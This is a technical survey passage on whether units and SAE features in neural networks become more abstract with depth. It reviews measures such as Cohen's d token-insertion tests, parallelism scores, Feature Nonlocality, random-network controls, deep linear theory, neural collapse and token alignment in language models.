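Researchers test whether a unit responds to a meaning by changing the text and measuring how the unit's activation changes. For the explanation "reconsidering a plan", for example, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives two sentences that separate the meaning from its usual cue, the word "wait". One describes turning back from a blocked route without using the word. The other asks somebody to wait by an entrance but involves no change of plan. If the explanation is right, the unit should activate on the first sentence and not on the second.

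Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, turned this idea into a two-stage test. They started with SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest difference in activity.

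In the first stage, they found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them, usually three, into ordinary text. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with the tokens} - \text{mean activation without them}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If the mean rises from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation is 2.5, *d* is 0.8. Ma and colleagues call a feature token-driven if *d* is at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it is at least 0.5, and weakly token-driven if it is at least 0.2. They call the feature context-dependent if *d* is below 0.2 or the effect is not statistically significant.

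Between 45% and 90% of the features were at least weakly token-driven, depending on the combination. In the three main models, 23% to 66% showed a large effect. A few words without any reasoning were therefore often enough to activate a supposed reasoning feature, though how often depends on how large an effect is required.

The second stage covered 248 of the context-dependent features. The language model Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's strongest examples and proposed a pattern the feature might detect. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning to remove the pattern. A counterexample counted if the text without reasoning raised the feature above half of its maximum activation, or if the paraphrase lowered it below 5%. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning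 followed.

This test is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature, so a feature that tracked reasoning most of the time could still fail. Even so, the results show that "reasoning" was too generous a description of these features, though Ma and colleagues accept that a model might represent reasoning through many features together.

Wang and colleagues use a looser standard. In a blind test, they count a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strong contexts, each from a different document, share a stable meaning or function. A surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, must not be enough to account for them. The test is applied to the feature itself, so making an explanation sound grander doesn't change the result. However, a feature for dogs could pass, because the test doesn't exclude things that can be perceived.

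They applied this test to 1,000 random features from each of several SAEs, all trained on layer 21 of the open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. With a standard SAE, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE whose input was the average activity over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. How abstract a layer appears therefore depends heavily on the kind of SAE, and a comparison between layers only makes sense if it uses the same kind throughout.

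Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why ordinary SAEs might favour surface cues. Suppose reasoning text adds a component of strength 1 in one direction, for a cue such as "wait", and components of strength 0.1 in 100 other directions, which vary with the wording. Both parts have the same total energy, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. In their simplified model, the penalty on feature activity subtracts a fixed amount from every component and sets any smaller component to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue's component falls to 0.8 and the other 100 become zero. Individual neurons have no such penalty, so this bias would not apply to them directly.

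### Is the concept the same in every context?

Neuroscientists also use "abstract" for a property of a whole group of neurons. In this sense, a layer represents a concept abstractly if the concept changes the layer's activity in the same way whatever else is present.

The usual measure is the parallelism score. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, explain it with red and blue squares and circles. Take the layer's average activity for red squares and subtract its average activity for red circles. The result, $u_{\text{red}}$, is the direction that encodes shape among red things. The same subtraction for blue things gives $u_{\text{blue}}$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

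$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\lVert u_{\text{red}} \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}$$

For example, a layer of two neurons might have average activities of (3, 1) for red squares, (1, 1) for red circles, (2.6, 3.2) for blue squares and (1, 2) for blue circles. Then $u_{\text{red}}$ is (2, 0) and $u_{\text{blue}}$ is (1.6, 1.2). Both have length 2, so the score is 3.2/4 = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean colour makes no difference to the direction of shape, and 0 would mean the two directions are perpendicular.

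This has a practical consequence for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a layer's activity. If a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red examples, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of blue examples along the probe's direction. The formula assumes that this spread is roughly normal and that the probe's threshold sits midway between the blue squares and blue circles. With a length of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the error is 2.3% for a score of 1, 5.5% for 0.8, and 50% for 0, which is no better than guessing.

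Yang and colleagues also prove that the score improves with depth in simple linear networks. The score can't rank single neurons, because a neuron's activity is one number, so each difference is either positive or negative and the cosine is always 1 or −1. A layer could also score highly for a concrete property such as redness, if it represented redness the same way for every shape.

### Feature Nonlocality

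*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) introduced Feature Nonlocality (FNL), a measure for SAE features that works for single units. FNL measures contextual reach, meaning how widely the parts of the text that influence a feature are spread.

The calculation starts from a token, at position *T*, where the feature is strongly active. For that token and each one before it, the researchers compute how much the feature's activation $z_a$ would change if the token's input vector $x_t$ changed slightly. They square the size of this gradient:

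$$J_a(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2$$

Dividing each value by the total turns the values into shares of influence that add up to 1:

$$p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}$$

The nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, in bits:

$$H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t)\log_2 p_a(t)$$

If one token has all the influence, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If the influence is spread evenly over eight tokens, each has a share of 1/8 and contributes 3/8 of a bit, for a total of 3 bits. If one token has half the influence and four others have 1/8 each, the total is 2 bits. Squaring the gradient gives extra weight to the strongest influences, so a token whose gradient is three times as large as another's gets 90% of their combined influence, compared with 75% without squaring.

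Lin and colleagues usually average this over a feature's 32 strongest activations, each with 128 tokens of context, so the maximum is 7 bits. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a feature for the name "Robert" scores near the bottom of the range. A feature for words that introduce relative clauses scores 3.2 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about nine tokens, and one that marks uncertainty scores 5.0 bits, equivalent to 32 tokens.

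That order looks right, but seven hand-picked features are weak evidence. For a broader check, Lin and colleagues repeated Ma and colleagues' token-insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step. Features with higher FNL were less sensitive to inserted tokens, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 in the four layers they tried. When they paired a context-dependent feature with a token-driven one, the context-dependent feature had the higher FNL in 73% to 84% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But the two groups overlap a lot, since their averages differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits.

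They then compared how much of a feature's activation remained after a paraphrase with how much remained after shuffling the tokens. A feature that responds to meaning should keep more of its activation after the paraphrase. This comparison's correlation with FNL was only 0.27 across 96 features, so FNL accounts for about 7% of the variation in rank. FNL is therefore useful for sorting large numbers of features, but a poor substitute for testing a particular feature with paraphrases.

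The results also depend somewhat on the type of text. In Gemma-2-2B, features ranked similarly on encyclopedia articles, maths problems and Python code, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama-3-8B, the rankings agreed less, with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.61.

FNL rises with depth in Gemma-2-2B and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. Other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern. The trend fits the expected move towards abstraction, but the nonlocality of the residual stream as a whole follows much the same curve. Attention brings information from other positions into the stream at every layer, so even an arbitrary direction would probably become more nonlocal with depth. Lin and colleagues call the trend suggestive but not conclusive.

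Reach can also differ from abstraction in either direction. A unit that counted the commas in a paragraph would have a high FNL but a very concrete explanation. Despite the name, the entropy doesn't depend on distance, so a feature that relied entirely on one token 100 positions back would score 0 bits.

### Abstract words for a simple unit

If explanations of later neurons use more abstract words, the neurons may be more abstract, or the explainer model may just be describing them more vaguely. Lin and colleagues give the example of two features that an explainer might both label "beauty". One could fire on the word itself and the other on descriptions of beautiful scenes that never use it. For each of six features in Gemma-2-2B, they found the features with the most similar descriptions, and each group covered most of the FNL range. So a description's wording is weak evidence of how much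 context the feature uses.

The control compares the abstract explanation with a plainer rival on passages where the two predict different activations. For the explanation "beauty", these could be descriptions of a sunset that avoid the word, and sentences about beauty salons. If "the word 'beauty'" predicts the activations just as well, there is no reason to prefer the abstract explanation. Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions on random text, which is not enough for this comparison because it rarely contains either the word or the idea.

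### Good explanations from an untrained network

High explanation scores don't show that a network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output and randomised the rest. They also used the models' saved weights from before training.

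Llama-3.1-70B generated explanations for 100 features from each SAE. It then used each explanation to predict whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that had activated the feature. The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models.

This can happen because a random network still receives the same input vector each time a given word appears. Some of its features will therefore fire mostly on that word, and an explanation such as "the word 'Robert'" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by running the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

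To control for this problem, researchers can run the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network and compare the two networks layer by layer. Only a difference between them is evidence that training produced the pattern. FNL needs the same comparison, because attention also mixes information between positions in an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues compared trained and randomised models using a simple measure of how token-specific a feature is, the entropy of its activation over different tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature fires on only one token and 2 bits if it fires equally on four. It rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. This difference is better evidence of learned abstraction than the explanation scores, which were similar for both kinds of model.

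Entropy can also be misleading. It was consistently high when the inputs were random noise, even though the explanations for those features were nearly useless. A feature may fire on many different tokens because they share a meaning or because its activity has no pattern. High entropy therefore suggests abstraction only if the explanation also predicts when the feature will fire.

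## Why should depth produce abstraction, and when should it not?

The argument from composition only explains why later layers can represent more complex patterns. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published a theory that gives a different reason why abstraction might increase with depth. "Abstract" here means that a concept changes a layer's activity in the same direction whatever else is present, which is the property behind the parallelism score. In the simple networks they study, each layer moves the representation part of the way from the geometry of the inputs to the geometry of the targets (the correct answers in the training data). Depth therefore increases abstraction if the targets are more abstract than the inputs, and reduces it if they are less abstract.

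### Signal and interaction

The theory covers two concepts with two values each, such as shape and colour. Let *s* be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and *c* be 1 for red and −1 for blue. A layer's average activity for any combination is then

$$r(s,c) = r_0 + s\,r_S + c\,r_C + sc\,r_{SC}$$

where $r_0$ is the overall average, $r_S$ is the effect of shape and $r_C$ is the effect of colour. The last term is the interaction, the part of shape's effect that depends on colour. Changing a circle into a square adds $2(r_S + r_{SC})$ among red things and $2(r_S - r_{SC})$ among blue things, so without an interaction the two changes would be identical. Yang and colleagues call the shape term the signal and the interaction the noise. If the two are perpendicular, the parallelism score depends only on their squared lengths, *S* for the signal and *I* for the interaction:

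$$\alpha = \frac{S - I}{S + I}$$

In the earlier example of a two-neuron layer, $r_S$ = (0.9, 0.3) and $r_{SC}$ = (0.1, −0.3). These give *S* = 0.9 and *I* = 0.1, so the score is again 0.8.

### What each layer contributes

A deep linear network has many layers but no nonlinearities, so each output is just a weighted sum of the inputs. Composition therefore can't explain any effect of depth in such a network, which makes it a useful test case.

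Training strengthens the signal and the interaction at different rates, and each grows faster the more of it the inputs and targets contain. Under the theory's assumptions, all the layers share this work equally. Every layer then multiplies the ratio *S*/*I* by the same factor, so the logarithm of the ratio changes in a straight line from the input to the last hidden layer. Half of that logarithm is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the score:

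$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{S}{I}$$

In a network with *L* hidden layers, the score at layer $\ell$ therefore follows

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(\ell)} = \left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{\ell}{L}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(L)}$$

where $\alpha_x$ is the score of the inputs. This holds throughout training. After long training, the last hidden layer reaches

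$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(L)}_\infty = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_x + \frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$$

where $\alpha_y$ is the score of the targets.

For example, let the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.9. Their arctanh values are 0.203 and 1.472. A single hidden layer falls halfway between these values, at 0.837, which is a score of 0.68. The last hidden layer scores 0.84 in a network with four hidden layers and 0.87 in one with nine. Adding layers brings the last one closer to the targets but never past them. In the four-layer network, *S*/*I* is 1.5 in the inputs and grows by a factor of about 1.66 per layer, so the hidden layers score 0.43, 0.61, 0.75 and 0.84.

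If the targets are perfectly abstract, $\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_y$ is infinite, and the score of every hidden layer, including the first, approaches 1. So in this model, the score rises gradually with depth only if the targets are not perfectly abstract or training is unfinished.

The second condition may be common. Yang and colleagues show that in networks with one hidden layer, the score typically rises above its final value during training and then falls back. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the peak is to 1 and the longer the score stays near it. If training stops during that period, the network would look more abstract than the formula for the last layer predicts.

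### Targets that are less abstract than the inputs

Now suppose the network has four outputs, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The target for a red square is (1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The difference between squares and circles is (1, −1, 0, 0) among red things and (0, 0, 1, −1) among blue things. These directions are perpendicular, so the targets score 0 for shape. If the inputs score 0.6, the last hidden layer scores 0.33 in a network with one hidden layer, 0.14 with four and 0.07 with nine. Here depth removes a shared direction for shape that was present in the inputs.

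Labels like these are normal in image classification, where each class usually has its own output and all classes are equally different from one another. The difference between the labels "cat" and "dog" is the same in bright and dim photographs, so the targets for that concept are perfectly abstract with respect to lighting. But the labels don't encourage a network to use one direction for a property that several classes share, such as having stripes. Yang and colleagues point out that the interaction in a language model's targets can be substantial, because the next token is a sample from a range of possible continuations.

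### Nonlinearities weaken a shared direction

A nonlinearity can make the effect of one concept depend on another. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum, *s* + *c*, is 2 for red squares, 0 for red circles and blue squares, and −2 for blue circles. Changing a circle into a square then adds 2 whatever the colour. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so the same change now adds 2 for red shapes and nothing for blue ones, and the neuron responds only to red squares.

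Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the attenuation law. The nonlinearity multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can't raise a positive score. The proof covers ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) and erf, an S-shaped function. It assumes infinitely wide layers whose weighted sums follow a normal distribution.

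The loss can be large. If colour accounts for 50% of the activity before ReLU, shape for 45% and the interaction for 5%, the score is 0.8 before ReLU and, by their formula, 0.38 afterwards.

The law only compares activity immediately before and after one nonlinearity. The next layer's weights can raise the score again, so a nonlinear network can still become more abstract with depth.

Nonlinearities also change what the network learns. In a linear network, perfectly abstract targets eventually produce a score of 1 whatever the inputs. Yang and colleagues show that this fails for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, even when shape and colour are equally strong. There, the score reaches 1 only if the inputs score at least 0, meaning that their interaction is no stronger than their signal. If the inputs score −0.73, the score before ReLU ends at −0.33, so the direction for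 shape among red things is partly opposite to the direction for shape among blue things. Networks that use erf stay much closer to the linear theory.

### Checks on trained networks and monkeys

Yang and colleagues first trained small ResNets, convolutional networks with connections that skip over layers, on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres with varying floors, walls, sizes and viewing angles. They trained networks with two, four, six and eight blocks of layers, 20 times each. The last layer's score rose with the number of blocks, and in the eight-block networks the score also rose from block to block. The linear theory leaves out these networks' nonlinearities and skip connections, so the trend seems to hold even in some networks that differ fairly widely from those the theory describes.

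They then tested DINOv3, a large image model from Meta with 24 blocks, on the same kind of pictures. The shape score again improved with depth. To test the attenuation law, they replaced the nonlinearity in one block at a time with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The score at the end of that block rose or stayed the same in every case. DINOv3's nonlinearity is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the proof doesn't cover.

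The test on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, concerned the attenuation law, not depth. It used 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua", for each of 18 language pairs. Each concept was the difference between two languages, and its score was the average cosine between the differences for individual word pairs. Making the last block's nonlinearity linear raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The accuracy of probes trained on half the word pairs and tested on the rest rose slightly, from 94.4% to 95.3%, although it fell for French and Spanish. The law therefore has some practical value for finding directions, but the gain is small, and a probe could evidently work well with a score of only about 0.2.

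Their last check used public recordings from two macaques, taken in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, and in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later one. The four categories were boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs or legs. With 88 recording sites from each area, the score was higher in IT by 0.68 for both concepts. A classifier trained to recognise limbs in one context was right 60% of the time in the other context using IT and 37% using V4. For naturalness, the figures were 66% and 39%. Guessing would give 50%, so the V4 directions tended to reverse between contexts. This fits the theory, but two areas can't establish a trend with depth, and one monkey contributed only 18 of the V4 sites.

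### What the exact result assumes

All of this supports the direction of the trend better than the exact formulas, which need several assumptions.

The straight line requires balanced layers, meaning that each layer strengthens a given term by the same factor. Yang and colleagues prove that layers balanced at the start of training stay balanced. They also prove that differences between the layers' squared factors persist during training, so layers that start unbalanced stay unbalanced. With unbalanced layers, the score could jump at one layer and fall at the next.

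The solution also requires that each combination has the same number of examples and that the signal, colour and interaction terms are perpendicular to one another. Otherwise the terms affect each other's growth, and the score no longer depends only on the sizes of the signal and the interaction. The theory also assumes that the output weights are always the best possible for the current hidden layer. In a simulation of ordinary training, this assumption made a clear difference early on but little difference later. No comparable exact solution exists for deep nonlinear networks, which include every network whose neurons people want to explain.

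### Does depth remove detail?

An older account treats abstraction as the loss of detail. To recognise a dog, for example, a network doesn't need the colour of the grass behind it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured this loss using mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable carries about another. In a plain chain of layers, no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. They proposed that training also makes each layer discard detail that the answer doesn't require.

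Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks had up to seven hidden layers of tanh neurons, whose activations follow an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely and the answer was yes or no, so an input carried 12 bits of information and the answer about 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they sorted each neuron's activations into 30 equal intervals. The layers first gained information about the answer, then lost information about the input for most of training. They believed this compression largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

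*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the result with tanh neurons but found no compression in the hidden layers with ReLU. (Andrew Saxe is also an author of the 2026 theory.) The paper traced the difference to the intervals. As a tanh neuron's weights grow, nearly all its activations end up close to −1 or 1, so they fall into just two of the 30 intervals and can convey only about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading out. Without intervals or added noise, the information would generally be infinite in both cases.

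They also found networks that performed well on new data without compressing. But their results supported one part of the original idea, since the hidden layers lost information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, even while their total information about the input increased. This selective loss is closer to what people usually mean by abstraction.

The debate continued partly because results depend heavily on how researchers estimate information. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression using estimators that adapt to a network's activity. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) avoided the problem by asking only how accurately a linear decoder can reconstruct a small patch of a layer's input from that layer's output.

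In seven of the nine image classifiers tested, among layers whose windows cover more than one position, the decoder recovered almost all the variance in the first layer but only 10% to 40% in the last. How much a layer compresses its input predicted recovery more consistently than depth did. In ResNet50, layers that increase the number of channels preserved nearly everything at every depth. Training had no uniform effect, since the gap between trained and random weights varied from network to network. Some of the loss with depth therefore comes from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned about which details matter.

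### Neural collapse

The evidence is stronger that detail disappears in the last hidden layer of a classifier, at least for training images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified essentially all their training images correctly. Across three architectures and seven datasets, the last hidden layer's activity for each class shrank towards a single point. These points became equally far apart, and each class's output weights lined up with its point. The network's decision then amounted to choosing the class with the nearest point.

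If collapse were complete, all training photographs in the same class would produce the same activity in that layer, so a poodle and a terrier would be indistinguishable there if both were labelled "dog". This is abstraction in the sense of ignoring differences within a class, but it doesn't imply a high parallelism score. If red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles are four separate classes, collapse puts them at equal distances from one another, and the score for shape is exactly 0.

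Papyan and colleagues found that performance on new images improved as collapse progressed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes the connection. It reports that a ResNet18 collapsed on its training images but not on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. Differences within a class can therefore still affect the last hidden layer on new images, which are the ones that matter for testing an explanation.

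### From layers to single neurons

All these results describe whole layers, and a layer's geometry doesn't determine what its neurons respond to. Suppose one neuron has activity *s* and the explanation "squares", and another has activity *c* and the explanation "red things". Rotating the layer's activity by 45 degrees gives two neurons with activities proportional to *s* + *c* and *s* − *c*. The layer still has the same parallelism scores and contains the same information, but neither neuron has a simple explanation any more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless", because so many different sets of weights perform almost equally well.

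A layer's score can also rise without every neuron becoming more abstract, because the signal *S* and interaction *I* are totals over all the neurons. A score of 0.8 could come from nine neurons that respond only to shape and one, equally strong, that responds only to a particular pairing of shape and colour, or from neurons that all mix the two kinds of response. To apply the theory to explanations, researchers would need to know how training divides the signal and interaction among neurons. They would also need to check that a neuron with a strong signal for one concept ignores the many other concepts in a real network.

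The nonlinearity is one reason to expect some order. It acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activity before it would change the result. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, studied its effect in networks with one hidden layer. The inputs formed four clusters, two in each of two classes. With tanh, all the neurons learned to distinguish the classes. With ReLU, some did, but others learned to distinguish the two clusters within a class. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that make its weighted sum positive, so training tends to strengthen its initial preference.

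The hidden layer in these networks came directly before the output, and the task required only the class. An accurate explanation of a ReLU neuron in that layer could still be narrower than the class, as if a neuron just before the output "dog" responded mainly to poodles.

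## Do explanations become more abstract through the layers of a language model?

Explanations in language models seem to grow more abstract with depth, but only up to about the middle of the network. In the last layers, features correspond to particular words again, because these layers have to produce the next token. Much of the recent evidence concerns SAE features or whole layers, so this pattern may not hold for every neuron.

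### The early evidence

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues had people read the pieces of text that most activated individual neurons in a 16-layer transformer and describe any patterns they saw. In the lower layers, people mostly found shallow patterns, such as texts that end with the same word. In the upper layers, they found more semantic patterns, such as texts about the same subject. Image networks show a similar progression from shallow to semantic patterns.

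Two years later, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to particular sequences of tokens, such as the two words of "social security". Names and long words often consist of several tokens, which a network has to combine before it can use the meaning of the whole name or word. A neuron that helps with this is slightly more abstract than one that responds to a single token, because it uses more context, but it still depends on the exact wording.

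However, the explanation scores that Bills and colleagues gave to GPT-2 XL's neurons generally fell with depth. Atkinson and Feucht described a similar decline in BERT, an older language model, using a different method that explains a feature from the short phrases that activate it. OpenAI found that its own method worked poorly on larger models, and suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

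Some late neurons may represent ideas too abstract for a short phrase, but a low score doesn't establish this, because a neuron with entirely concrete triggers can score just as badly. If a neuron fires equally strongly on *n* rare, unrelated words and the explanation mentions only one, the correlation between predicted and true activations is about 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two words and 0.5 for four.

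A late neuron's main function may also be what it outputs. The Llama neuron that adds "John", for example, would probably get a low score even though its function is simple and concrete, whereas an abstract neuron can score well if the simulator recognises the idea in new text. The falling scores therefore show that the method works less well in later layers, but not that those layers are more abstract.

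### From recognising tokens to predicting them

One way around this problem is to work out a feature's role from the network's weights instead of from examples of text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each SAE feature with the vectors that the model uses for tokens at its input and output. For feature *i* and token *t*, they calculated two scores:

$$\text{input}_i(t) = W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot E_t \qquad\qquad \text{output}_i(t) = \text{norm}(W^{\text{dec}}_i) \cdot U_t$$

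$W^{\text{enc}}_i$ contains the weights the SAE uses to read the feature from the residual stream, and $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ is the direction the feature adds back. $E_t$ is the vector that represents the token at the input, $U_t$ contains the weights that produce its logit, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before computing logits. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature raises the token's logit.

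For each kind of score, Liu and Deng took a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens and checked whether those tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors. They also checked whether the scores were concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. They call a feature "semantic" if it passes all three tests, but "token-aligned" is a clearer name, because the tests favour features for variants of a single word. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B has "ex", "Ex" and "EX" among its top output tokens. Another has "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", so a token-aligned feature can also group words that are related in meaning but not in spelling.

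The share of token-aligned features changed with depth as follows:

| Model | Tokens compared | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Output | High | Lower | High |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Input | High | Lower | High |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Output | Near zero | Rising | Over 50% at the final layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Input | Very high | Negligible after the first third | Negligible |

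The two families differ because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, while Llama 3.1 uses separate ones. In Gemma 2, a feature that recognises the input token "ice" also tends to align with the output token "ice", so each comparison picks up both input and output roles. These roles can be separated in Llama 3.1, where early features recognise input tokens and late features predict output tokens. The same pattern probably produces the two ends of the U-shape in Gemma 2.

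The 50% figure depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. For Llama's output tokens, they set each threshold at the median for layer 20 of 32, so half of that layer's features pass each test by design. The average share across all layers was 20.8% with the median, 33.4% with the 25th percentile and 6.9% with the 75th. The trend with depth depends less on the thresholds. Across this range, the ranking of layers by output alignment had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original in all three models. The ranking for input tokens was less stable, with a correlation as low as 0.72 in the smaller Gemma model.

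Liu and Deng also had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge whether a feature's top five tokens shared one meaning, and its answers mostly agreed with their classification. This was a fairly easy check, because they included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three.

An ablation experiment gives better evidence that the output scores reflect what features do. In eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers sampled 100 token-aligned features and found the text that activated each one most. They set the feature to zero at that position and measured the change in the logit of its top output token. For comparison, they did the same with a feature that had failed all three tests but was active at the same position.

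The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers, and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. A drop of 0.8 in a token's logit divides its odds against any other token by about 2.2, and a drop of 7.1 divides them by about 1,200.

Some of this gap was inevitable, because the researchers chose the token to suit the first feature in each pair. The change in all the output probabilities together is a fairer measure, and it was also much larger for the token-aligned features. Even this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers used the text that most activated the token-aligned feature, and they matched the length of the two features' directions but not their activations. The experiment therefore shows that these features affect the tokens they point to, but is less informative about how much more they matter than other features. It also tests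 only the output scores, since removing a feature can't show which tokens activate it.

Some of the middle-layer features that neither recognise nor predict particular tokens direct attention. Each attention layer gives every position a "query" and a "key", and a position attends more to another when its query matches the other's key more closely. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would change the queries and keys in the next layer. The resulting attention scores were largest in the middle layers of both model families, though they were positive in Gemma 2 and mostly negative in Llama 3.1. Removing features that focus a query on a few targets changed attention far more than removing comparison features.

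So a feature that doesn't match any token doesn't necessarily represent an abstract concept. For example, it might help the model find the subject of a verb, even if an explainer model's description of it is vague and general.

The return to tokens fits Yang and colleagues' theory that each layer moves the representation towards the geometry of the targets. A language model's targets are tokens, so there is no reason to expect its last layers to be the most abstract.

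### Rules that survive a change of vocabulary

The most direct evidence of abstraction in the middle layers comes from *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a layer represents a rule in the same way when the words change. The rules were six patterns of repeated words (AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB). For example, ABBA could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or, in a second vocabulary that shared no words with the first, as "oil pig pig oil". Each input contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third.

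For each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the rule from inputs in one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. A probe that relied on particular words would fail this test. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, their main model. Probes trained to identify the last word of the input did worse at around the same depth. The general pattern was the same in two other Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

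This is a good test of independence from surface form, but only accuracy above 50% would show that the layer had used the complete examples as well as the unfinished one. Random guessing among six rules would be right 17% of the time. However, the rules come in pairs with the same first three letters, such as AABA and AABB, so a probe that recognised only the pattern of the unfinished example could narrow the rule down to two and be right 50% of the time. That pattern would still be abstract in a modest sense, since "same, same, different" doesn't depend on the words.

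The middle layers add more information about the rule and less about the last word. The probes used only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the word may still be present in the stream from earlier layers even where the probe results for it are weaker.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the overall geometry of each layer's activity in the two vocabularies and found more similarity in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence than the probe results, because some rules in the comparison had three letters and others four, so some of the similarity could come from sequence length.

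To find out whether the middle layers matter for reasoning, they ranked attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, by whether each seemed to combine information with other heads or mainly to preserve it. The combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma 3, removing these heads first reduced accuracy on school maths problems more than removing heads at random, while removing the preserving heads first did the least damage. This suggests that the combining heads are important for maths. But the random heads came from nearly all depths, so the difference could partly reflect where the combining heads are located. Comparing them with other heads from the same layers would help to separate the two explanations.

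The rule test also gives little evidence about whether features represent things that nobody can see or touch, another common meaning of "abstract". In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list what came to mind for words such as "justice". Compared with people, the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states. The best model's answers correlated with people's at only about 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was above 0.9.

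Two Gemma 3 models had SAE features related to the senses and to social life, and activating these features more strongly made the models mention more properties of that kind. So the models have some of this information but don't use it as people do. A feature explained as "justice" may therefore have more to do with the words that usually appear near "justice" than a reader would assume.

### Four proposed stages

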